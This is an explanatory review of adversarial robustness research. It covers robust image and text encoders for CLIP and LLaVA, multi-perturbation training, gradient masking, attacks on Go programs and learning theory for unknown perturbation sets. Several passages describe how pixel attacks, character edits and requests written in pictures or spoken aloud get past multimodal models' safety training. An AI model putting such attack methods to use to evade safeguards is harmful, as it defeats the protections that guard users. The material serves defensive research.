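Because the embeddings stay close to CLIP's, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping them close also limits how robust the encoder can become. They used encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on captioned web images without this constraint, then trained LLaVA to work with them.

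They also tried adversarial training of the combined model. For each training picture, they used three steps of projected gradient descent to search for the pixel change, up to 4/255, that most increased the loss on the correct answer. They then updated the projection network and the language model but kept the image encoder fixed.

The next table shows average results on two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with 500 pictures from each. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100, while question scores are percentages. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training.

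| Image encoder | Further adversarial training | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | Below 1 | 36.6 | Below 1 |
| FARE | No | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Web-trained robust encoder | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Web-trained robust encoder | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

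Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. When the encoder was already robust, further adversarial training added 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 on questions. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, it nearly halved the caption score on unaltered pictures and gave no protection. A likely reason is that the language model can't recover information the encoder has lost. Updating the robust encoder as well reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

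The table doesn't prove that staying close to CLIP's embeddings holds FARE back. The web-trained encoder has the same architecture as FARE's but was trained on far more images, which could explain much of the gap. Malik and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training on captioned images matters more than scale alone. But their main example of an encoder trained without captions is a smaller network trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of captions from those of size and data.

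### Larger pixel changes and bad weather

Malik and colleagues tested their models well outside the training limit. They paired altered pictures with about 1,200 text prompts meant to elicit toxic language, and used a classifier to count the toxic outputs. The models had no training against jailbreaks. The table gives these counts at three pixel limits. Sim-CLIP is another encoder whose embeddings stay close to CLIP's.

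| Image encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Web-trained robust encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Web-trained, with further adversarial training | 196 | 252 | 261 |

A limit of 128/255 is 32 times the one used in training and large enough for an attacker to turn any picture grey. The web-trained encoder still roughly halved the number of toxic outputs at this limit, which is good evidence that robustness to tiny pixel changes can extend to much larger ones. FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP at 128/255, although it had worked well at 16/255.

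The exact numbers are less reliable than they look. The count for ordinary CLIP fell from 573 to 503 between the first two limits, but a looser limit allows every change that a tighter one does, so the best attack should never get weaker as the limit rises. The attack evidently missed the worst pictures, which may account for part of the gap between FARE and CLIP at 128/255. The comparison also lacks a row for unaltered pictures, so we can't tell how many toxic outputs the prompts would have produced without an attack.

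The robust encoders did less well against ordinary image damage. Malik and colleagues measured how far caption scores fell between the mildest and most severe versions of 15 common corruptions. Ordinary CLIP lost a smaller share of its score than the web-trained robust encoder on ten of them. In fog, CLIP lost 14%, the web-trained robust encoder 61% and FARE 84%. With reduced contrast, CLIP lost 31% and the web-trained robust encoder about 95%. The web-trained robust encoder lost a smaller share than CLIP on some others, including JPEG compression and warping. Similarly, training image classifiers on faint noise helps unevenly against other changes.

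Malik and colleagues tested how well models answer questions about text in photographs, but not how they respond to harmful requests written in pictures. Ordinary CLIP scored 42.9%, FARE 31.0% and the web-trained encoder 39.0%. Reading well is desirable, but it means that a model with the web-trained encoder can probably read a harmful request too. A model with a poor encoder might resist such requests only because it can't read them.

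### Robust text encoders

CLIP's text encoder can be attacked too, for instance by changing a single letter in a search query. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts FARE to text. Its method, LEAF, trains the text encoder to give a slightly misspelled sentence the embedding that CLIP gave the original sentence. The perturbation set contains sentences made by inserting, deleting or replacing at most one character.

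To find a harmful edit, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the most damaging position. It then tries 50 random characters there and trains on the most damaging one. The search takes about 3 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 seconds for the fastest version of an earlier attack that searches more thoroughly.

A single edit can change a sentence's meaning, as when "boat" becomes "goat". LEAF therefore excludes edits that create new English words. Without this rule, training the text encoder for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%, presumably because the encoder learned to treat some different words as the same. Though small, the perturbation set included sentences with different meanings, just as a ball around a harmful request can contain a harmless one.

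Abad Rocamora and colleagues then tested all four pairings of an ordinary or robust image encoder with an ordinary or robust text encoder. They attacked ImageNet photographs with pixel changes of up to 2/255, and news articles from the AG-News dataset with one character edit each. The figures are the percentages classified correctly.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attacked | News, no attack | News, attacked |
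|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Robust | Ordinary | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Robust | Robust | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Making only CLIP's image encoder robust barely changed accuracy on attacked news articles, and making only the text encoder robust left accuracy on attacked photographs at zero. The second result is unsurprising, because the encoders are separate networks and training one doesn't repair the other. But it shows that a shared embedding space isn't enough for robustness to spread between them.

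LEAF also helped against more edits than it had trained on. In a test of searching for pictures by caption, two edits reduced the share of searches that ranked the right picture first from 49.1% to 30.7% with ordinary encoders, and from 48.7% to 40.2% with robust ones. However, these edits were only misspellings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that replace whole words, because such replacements often change the meaning, so LEAF's results don't cover rewording.

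They also didn't test attacks that change the picture and the text together. A classifier that withstands each change separately may not withstand both at once. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer whenever a score is above zero, and the score starts at 0.5. If the worst allowed change to the picture lowers the score by 0.3, and the worst allowed change to the text does the same, either change alone leaves the score at 0.2, and the classifier is still right. If the effects add up, both changes together lower the score to −0.1, and the classifier gets the answer wrong.

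### Describing each class in more than one way

Attacks on CLIP usually push a picture's embedding away from one short phrase, such as "a photo of a platypus". In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that these attacks often fail when CLIP compares the picture with fuller descriptions. They altered pictures of six kinds of animal, and every alteration reduced the similarity to the short phrase. Only 64.8% reduced the similarity to descriptions written by a language model, and only 28.6% did so when the comparison also used separate regions of each picture.

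Their method, SAFT, therefore trains the image encoder on pictures that move away from several descriptions at once. A language model writes the descriptions, and SAFT keeps the five whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name, to remove any that are wrong or irrelevant. The attack then minimises the average similarity between the picture and these descriptions:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(v,t_k)\;=\;\hat v\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat t_k\Big)$$

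Here v is the embedding of the altered picture, the tₖ are the embeddings of the K descriptions, and a hat means that a vector has been scaled to length 1. The equation follows from the definition of cosine similarity and shows that attacking the average similarity is the same as pushing the picture away from a single point, the mean of the description embeddings. SAFT therefore gives the pixel attack a better target, but doesn't search for the most harmful wording.

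SAFT perturbs only pixels, by up to 1/255. After training on a small version of ImageNet, it averaged 35.35% accuracy under attack on 15 other datasets, compared with 31.50% for the previous best method. Accuracy on unaltered images was also slightly higher (55.3% against 54.6%). Removing the filter on descriptions lowered accuracy under attack to 33.64%, still above the previous best, so fuller descriptions seem to help even without the filter.

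The experiments include two "unseen" attacks, AutoAttack and C&W, but both search the same set of perturbations, within the 1/255 limit. Under AutoAttack, SAFT's lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.2 (30.06% against 28.89%), so some of its advantage in the main test probably reflects a weaker attack. SAFT kept its lead when the researchers tried 13 versions of the phrase used to name each class, on three datasets. That suggests the image encoder isn't tied to one wording, but the researchers didn't choose the wordings to cause errors.

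### Training on both at once

The defence that changes images and text together comes from research on online shopping. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) studies recommender systems that use a product's photograph and description to decide which customers should see it. A dishonest seller might alter both to get an unpopular product recommended more often.

Xian and colleagues noticed that some customers' recommendations depend mostly on the photograph and others' mostly on the description. An attack that optimises each separately may therefore appeal to different customers. Their method, UAT-MC, adds a term that encourages the two changes to work in the same direction:

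$$\max_{\Delta_v,\Delta_t}\ L(\theta,\,v+\Delta_v,\,t+\Delta_t)+\alpha\cos\big(\nabla_{\Delta_v}L,\ \nabla_{\Delta_t}L\big)$$

Here v and t are the embeddings of the photograph and the description, and each change can be up to 10% of the embedding's ℓ2 length. The cosine is largest when the gradients for the two embeddings point in the same direction, and α sets the weight given to the cosine. Training then adjusts the model to rank products correctly despite the changes. Since nobody knows in advance which product a seller will promote, training treats every product as a possible target.

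In one test with clothing, an attack on an undefended model raised the share of customers who saw an unpopular product among their top 50 recommendations from 0.036% to 1.44%. After adversarial training without the extra term, the attack raised it from 0.031% to 0.31%. With UAT-MC, the share rose only from 0.030% to 0.038%, but recall fell by 13%. Recall measures how many of the products a customer chose appear among their top ten recommendations.

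The extra term wasn't always so useful. For a different model and a dataset of baby products, the attack raised the share to about 0.52% with or without the term. The term also made the attack itself only slightly stronger, increasing the final share on the undefended clothing model from 1.42% to 1.44%. It's therefore unclear why training with it sometimes helps so much. The main explanation, that it produces much harder training examples, doesn't fit these numbers well.

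The seller's goal in these tests differed from the training objective, but the attacks made the same kind of change. The main experiments added noise to embeddings, with limits no larger than the largest used in training. Xian and colleagues didn't edit photographs or rewrite descriptions in those experiments, so the results don't show whether UAT-MC would stop a seller who did. They also didn't test chatbots, where the aim is to prevent harmful answers rather than to rank products correctly.

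### Does safety training in text carry over to images?

A model that has learned to refuse a typed request might also refuse it when it appears in a picture, because the same language model writes the answer in both cases. Li and colleagues describe a defence that relies on this. It trains only the language model, using text, to steer harmful context towards safer responses. Another defence in their survey passes the content of a picture through a text-only process to use the model's existing safety training.

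But Jain and colleagues report that safety training is usually strongest for text, and that attackers have exploited the difference. In one study they cite, harmful requests often got past models' safety training when they were spoken. In another, changing the language and accent made spoken attacks considerably more successful. Other studies found that pictures were a major source of harmful answers. So safety training can fail to carry over from text to other kinds of input, although we can't tell from the surveys how often this happens in the newest models. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogue, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

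The failed attempt to train LLaVA on attacked pictures with an ordinary CLIP encoder is more direct evidence that training the language model has limits. Since that training didn't help while the encoder stayed fragile, training on text alone seems unlikely to do better against small pixel changes. However, the experiment measured captions and answers, which depend on accurate information from the picture. Refusing a typed request may be easier, because the model only has to recognise the request despite a misleading picture.

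When a request is written in a picture, the encoder may work perfectly, and the outcome depends on whether the language model treats the words as it would typed ones. Researchers could measure this by presenting the same harmful requests as typed text, as text in a picture, and split between the two, before and after text-only safety training. None of the four defence studies made that comparison.

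## Why not train on every kind of attack?

When an attack gets past a model, developers can collect examples of it and add them to the training data. This often works for attacks they already know about, such as harmful questions rephrased in the past tense.

Nobody can list every kind of attack, training against one kind can weaken a model against another, and attackers can combine known attacks or develop new ones after training. The second problem has the most developed theory, but it is probably the least serious in practice, because models trained on several kinds of attack usually withstand a mixed set of attacks much better than models trained on one.

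### Too many attacks to list

A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can receive about 10¹⁰² different prompts of 20 tokens. A billion computers each checking a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Most of these prompts are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible prompts, and checking them at a million per second would take about three million years.

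Training can still be feasible when the number of possible attacks is very large. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each of an image's 3,072 numbers take up to 17 values, so the ball around one image can contain about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Adversarial training is feasible here because the ball is simple to define and gradients guide the search towards adversarial images inside it.

The harder problem is that there's no agreed list of the kinds of change an attacker might make. Rotation, snow, translation and a change of tense each need their own search procedure, and someone has to think of each one first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. It cites a project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The value of such a collection depends on how well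 models trained on it generalise to attacks that nobody submitted.

Each new kind of attack also adds to the computation needed for training. If every search takes ten steps, training on one kind of attack needs about 11 passes through the model per example, including the final update. Training on the worst of 19 kinds, the number that Kaufmann and colleagues assembled for images, would need about 191. Developers can avoid most of this extra computation by picking one kind at random for each example, but the model is then trained on the most harmful attack less often.

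### Two attacks that no classifier can withstand together

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. They call two kinds of change mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two. With two equally common classes, this means an average error of at least 50%.

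Their example is a simple artificial task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature x₀ and d weak features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But when the label is +1, the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

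An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by twice its mean, which moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200 and reduces accuracy to 2.3%. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can change the sum by only 2, which barely affects accuracy, but can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the strong feature, assumed to be right 95% of the time, and of one that uses only the weak features.

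| Classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 0.04 | ℓ1 attack, 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |

No classifier can do better than 50% on this average (Theorem 1). Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker takes an input labelled +1 and lowers all its weak features by 0.04. The strong feature still points to +1, but the weak features now have the same distribution as those of an input labelled −1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce the same combination from an input labelled −1 by flipping its strong feature. A classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so whichever label it gives will be wrong for one of them.

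Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 to this mixture, and q the probability that it answers +1 to the reverse mixture, where the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks then add up to

$$\tfrac12(1+p-q)+\tfrac12(1+q-p)=1$$

These are only two of the attacks within the limits, so the worst attacks can only lower the total.

Theorem 2 covers ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. They also make the strong feature normally distributed, with mean y and variance 1/α². Shifting a picture by up to three pixels in each direction, for example, gives 7 × 7 = 49 positions. A classifier that relies on the strong feature may look for it in the wrong place, while one that ignores all N positions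 must rely on the weak features, which ℓ∞ noise can reverse. The average error is at least

$$\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

so the two kinds of change become almost mutually exclusive when N is large. The formula leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give a specific figure for 49 positions.

### Why the theorems may not apply to photographs

The artificial task contains only features that one attacker or the other can reverse. A photograph of a ship also has an overall shape, which survives both faint noise and a few altered pixels. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their distributions are much simpler than real data, but they suggest that current models may face similar conflicts because these models rely on superficial statistical patterns.

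The attacks in the proof also give inputs labelled +1 the same distribution as inputs labelled −1, so a person couldn't tell them apart either. With photographs, researchers usually limit the changes so that the subject stays recognisable. If people can recognise a picture after either kind of change, some way of classifying it withstands both. The theorems therefore show that a conflict is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether image classifiers face one.

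### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on several attacks. In both, they used each attack to create an adversarial example from every training image. The "average" strategy trains on all of these examples, and the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss for each image.

They judged each model by its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every one of the attacks. If there were no conflict, a single model could do as well against each kind of attack as the best specialist, a model trained on only one kind. Its union accuracy could then be as high as the lowest of the specialists' scores. The table compares this ceiling with the results of the "max" strategy. The last column shows accuracy when the attacker may also blend two kinds of change in one image.

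| Dataset | Kinds of attack | Ceiling without conflict | Union accuracy | Accuracy against blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 71.8% | 52.4% | Not tested |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

In three of the four cases, union accuracy is 5 to 8 points below the ceiling. Tramèr and Boneh say that models trained on several kinds of attack usually make 5% to 10% more errors than specialists. That is a real loss, but training on only one kind of attack is much worse. On MNIST, the best specialist's union accuracy against the three norms was only 6.8%. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 specialist reached 53.1% against the two norms, 8 points below the model trained on both.

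The CIFAR-10 models also classified all their training images correctly under attack. They could therefore meet both demands at once on those images, but this didn't fully carry over to new ones. This suggests that a shortage of training data is at least part of the problem, whereas the conflict in the theorem would remain no matter how much data a model had.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a second cause of the poor result for the three norms on MNIST. It occurs when harmful changes exist but the gradient doesn't help an attack find them. PGD then fails, and the model looks more robust than it is.

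Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the first layer of a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 0.3. It had learned filters that output zero for any pixel below about 0.3:

$$z=\max\big(0,\ a\,(x-0.3)\big)$$

Here x is a pixel's brightness and a is a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and an ℓ∞ attack can't raise them above 0.3, so these filters block it. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack can raise a few pixels much further. Changing one from 0 to 0.5 would increase the filter's output from 0 to 0.2a, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so PGD can't use it to find which pixels to change.

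This network kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 74.7% for a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks. Under an attack that doesn't use gradients, its accuracy fell to 14.0%, while the ℓ2-trained network kept 81.7%. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same kind of filter. They lowered their training loss partly by making harmful inputs harder for the search to find. Adding another kind of attack to training therefore helps only if the search keeps finding harmful inputs as the model changes.

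Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found a similar problem with a different attack. They averaged the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the image, which helps the search leave flat regions. An ℓ∞-trained MNIST network kept 92.8% accuracy under ordinary ℓ2 PGD and 0% under the new attack. When training alternated between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ examples, accuracy was 73.2% under ordinary PGD and 18.3% under the new attack. The ℓ2 limit of 4 was twice the one Tramèr and Boneh used, and the changes to the images were noticeable. In a further test with a limit of 2, accuracy under the new attack was 41%.

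Li and colleagues saw no such effect on CIFAR-10, but masking also occurs outside MNIST. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ1 PGD attacks. The network resisted those attacks reasonably well, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added ℓ1 attacks that don't need gradients.

### What later work improved

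Maini and colleagues replaced the separate searches with a single one that can switch between norms. At every step, it works as follows.

1. Take one trial step for each norm from the current altered image.
2. Project each result back into the ball for its norm.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

Compared with the better of the two older strategies, this increased union accuracy against the three norms from 42.1% to 58.4% on MNIST and from 40.6% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10 in their tests. Training also became less sensitive to its settings. On MNIST, the "max" strategy exceeded 40% accuracy in only one in ten of the configurations they tried, while the new method exceeded 50% accuracy in about four in ten.

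The advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared in a later comparison. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports AutoAttack results for six methods on the same small network. The "max" strategy has a union accuracy of 44.0% and Maini and colleagues' method 43.9%. Training on one attack picked at random for each example takes less computation but gives 40.4%.

Jiang and Singh found that a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness after one more pass through the data with ℓ1 attacks. To reduce this conflict, their method, RAMP, finds the images that the network still classifies correctly under one attack and trains it to give similar predictions when the other attack changes those images. It also mixes in useful parts of ordinary training. On the small network, RAMP reached 44.6%, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

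Larger networks and more data made a bigger difference. A much larger network with extra pretraining data reached 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning with RAMP. Its accuracy was 54.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, 74.6% under ℓ2 and 57.9% under ℓ1, so an attacker who could choose among them gained little over one who always used ℓ∞. On ImageNet, the best union accuracy was 29.1%.

Recent gains have been small. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty that discourages correlation between a network's weights. Combined with RAMP, the penalty raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% when the ℓ∞ limit was 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with a looser ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and a looser ℓ2 limit. The penalty added less than one percentage point in each case, while loosening the limits lowered accuracy by about 22 points.

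The same conflict arises in training for provable robustness. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) extends this training to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, which involves managing a trade-off between the two. All these results concern changes that researchers chose in advance, nearly all of them within norm balls. They show that the known conflicts are manageable, but not that training on more kinds of attack will eventually protect a model against the rest.

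### Blending two attacks

A model may withstand two kinds of attack separately but fail when an attacker combines them. This can happen with noise and rotation, or with changes to pictures and text. Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who must split a fixed budget between attacks, using, for example, 30% of the allowed rotation and 70% of the allowed noise.

Splitting the budget between two norms doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier. Suppose the worst ℓ∞ change lowers the classifier's score by 0.6 and the worst ℓ1 change lowers it by 0.4. Combining half of each lowers it by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, less than the full ℓ∞ change does. Neural networks behave roughly like linear classifiers close to an image, and the blend of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise in the earlier table reduced accuracy by only about 3 points.

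Rotation is different because it changes which noise does the most damage. Theorem 4 shows that, in a version of the artificial task, an attack that blends rotation with ℓ∞ noise is strictly stronger than one that uses only one of them, even against a linear classifier. In the experiments, the attacker tried random small rotations and shifts, added the best noise the remaining budget allowed, and kept the most harmful result. This cut accuracy by about 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, although the models had trained on both kinds of change.

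Developers could train on blends too, but the number of blends grows quickly. Nineteen kinds of change form 171 pairs, 969 groups of three and more than 500,000 combinations in all. Training on every combination would be practical only if models could learn to handle most of them from a few examples. Whether they can also matters for defending language models, since some researchers suspect that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tactics.

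### New attacks on Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether repeated training can eventually exhaust an attacker's options. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why Go should favour the defender. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can make only legal moves. Every game is already a contest, so a program shouldn't have to give up ordinary skill to become robust.

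The defenders also knew which attack to defend against. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that captures a large ring of the victim program's stones, which the program wrongly evaluates as safe. One of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help. The original attacking program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

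KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Versions trained this way stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against one of these versions and raised the attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation used for the defence. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. The developers added examples of the new attacks, but another variation on the ring attack still worked.

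Tseng and colleagues tested two further defences. The first spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the error. The table shows how often new attacks beat each defended program. KataGo chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it explores before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

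| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring and gift positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
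| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the program beat all the attackers it had trained against in the great majority of games, at least when it searched moderately. A separately trained attacker still won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the program's training computation. Its win rate fell to 4% when the program searched more deeply, so the defence had made attacks harder. But the final round's attacker, which had trained for longer than the separate one, remained effective even at 65,536 visits.

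Almost all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and can easily teach a beginner how to respond to all of them. KataGo therefore failed mainly because it learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Training on more examples would help only if KataGo generalised better from them or if they covered nearly every variation.

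The attackers could query a frozen copy of the Go program's network as often as they liked and play against it for as long as training required. An attacker on a commercial chatbot may face usage limits, and the company can change the model in the meantime. But a chatbot accepts far more varied inputs than a Go program, and its developers can't define failure as clearly as losing a game.

Developers of language models are in a similar contest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them updating models in response to new attacks while attackers keep finding more. It also shows that, for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the success rates companies reported for prompt injection within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high.

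Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so they recommend looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. They also suggest updating a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

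## Can a learner be robust without knowing what an attacker may change?

KataGo's developers had no list of every ring an attacker might build, so they learned about each weakness from a successful attack. Learning theorists have studied what a learner can guarantee when, as here, the perturbation set is unknown.

Researchers have proved that a learner can be robust without knowing what an attacker may change, if it gets information some other way. It can query an attacker during training, or it can see the test inputs in advance and decline to answer some of them. Another proof gives an upper bound on the harm from an attack broader than the one used in training, provided that the model's internal features don't vary much under the broader attack. None of these proofs gives a useful guarantee for a large neural network.

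### Two measures of difficulty

The theory measures how hard a task is by the class of rules the learner chooses from. One simple class is thresholds on a line, where each rule assigns A to every number up to some cut-off and B to every number above it. The learner has to find the cut-off.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold can label 0.3 as B and 0.6 as A, so thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. A learner needs roughly d/ε randomly drawn examples to reach an error rate of ε, where d is the VC dimension.

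The Littlestone dimension applies when an adversary picks each example after seeing how the learner would answer. It is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner while at least one rule in the class still fits all the labels. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the adversary first asks about 0.5. If the learner answers A, the adversary reveals that the label is B and then asks about 0.25. If the learner answers B, the adversary reveals that the label is A and then asks about 0.75. Each mistake halves the range of possible cut-offs but never empties it, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With only 1,024 possible cut-offs, the adversary could force only ten mistakes. Theorists call a class learnable online if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

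When the learner knows the perturbation set, a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that the number of training examples need only grow in proportion to the VC dimension, where the previous bound was exponential. The method draws random samples from the training data, finds the rule with the lowest worst-case error on each, and takes a majority vote. The vote is essential for some classes, even some with a VC dimension of 1, because no algorithm that outputs a single rule from the class can learn to be robust. Plain adversarial training outputs one network, so it can fail in principle even if its search is perfect. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) also assumes that the perturbation set is known.

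### Learning from an attacker

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that do not know the perturbation set but have access to an attacker. In the strongest version, the learner can query a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a rule f and an example x with label y. The oracle either confirms that f predicts y for every altered version of x in the perturbation set, or returns one, z, that f misclassifies.

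Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses an online learner, which updates its rule after each mistake.

1. Start with the online learner's first rule.
2. Ask the oracle about each training example in turn.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified z, give z and its correct label to the online learner, which updates the rule.
4. Stop after a full pass through the data without a mistake.

Suppose that some rule in the class is right about every altered version of every example. The best online learner then makes at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, so the algorithm updates its rule at most L times. With 1,024 thresholds and 1,000 training examples, it needs at most ten updates and 11 passes, or 11,000 queries. To bring the error under attack below ε with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs

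$$m=O\!\left(\frac{L+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

training examples and about m × L queries.

The size of the perturbation set doesn't appear in this formula, so a set too large to list is no obstacle in itself, as long as an oracle can search it. Developers could also cover several kinds of attack by building an oracle for each and querying them all.

But someone still has to build the oracle, and a perfect one has to search the whole perturbation set, which Montasser and colleagues acknowledge is generally intractable even for simple sets. Nobody could build one for "every rewording that keeps the meaning". In that sense, the method moves the problem of defining the set from the learner to the oracle.

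The guarantee also weakens if no rule in the class is perfect. A similar algorithm then guarantees an error of at most twice the best achievable, plus ε. Montasser and colleagues have another algorithm for which the number of training examples required doesn't depend on L, but the number of queries is exponential in other measures of the class. The 2026 bagging result reduces the number of queries to a polynomial, still multiplied by L.

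### How an attacker keeps finding mistakes

The dependence on L is unavoidable for some classes, such as thresholds. Suppose the data contains only two equally common inputs, 0 with label A and 1 with label B. The attacker may raise the 0 to any number up to a cut-off t, or lower the 1 to any number above t. The learner knows everything except t, and the rule that labels numbers up to t as A and numbers above t as B is always right.

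The learner starts with a cut-off of 0.5. The attacker raises the 0 to 0.51, which the learner wrongly labels B. The learner moves its cut-off to 0.75, and the attacker lowers the 1 to 0.74, which the learner wrongly labels A. The learner tries 0.62, and the attacker raises the 0 to 0.63. After any number of rounds, a gap remains between the highest A and the lowest B, and some t in that gap fits everything the attacker has done.

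Even if the learner's cut-off differs from t by only 0.001, the attacker can still move one of the two inputs into the gap between them, so the error under attack stays at 50%. More data doesn't help, because the learner already knows the whole distribution.

Montasser and colleagues use this game to prove a lower bound. If a class contains k thresholds, some perturbation set forces the learner to make at least ½ log₂(k − 1) queries, which is five when k = 1,025. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily many thresholds, so no fixed number of queries is enough. Together with CycleRobust, this bound proves that robust learning with a perfect oracle is possible exactly when the class is learnable online. Thresholds on the real line are not learnable online, although a learner that knows the perturbation set can easily learn them robustly.

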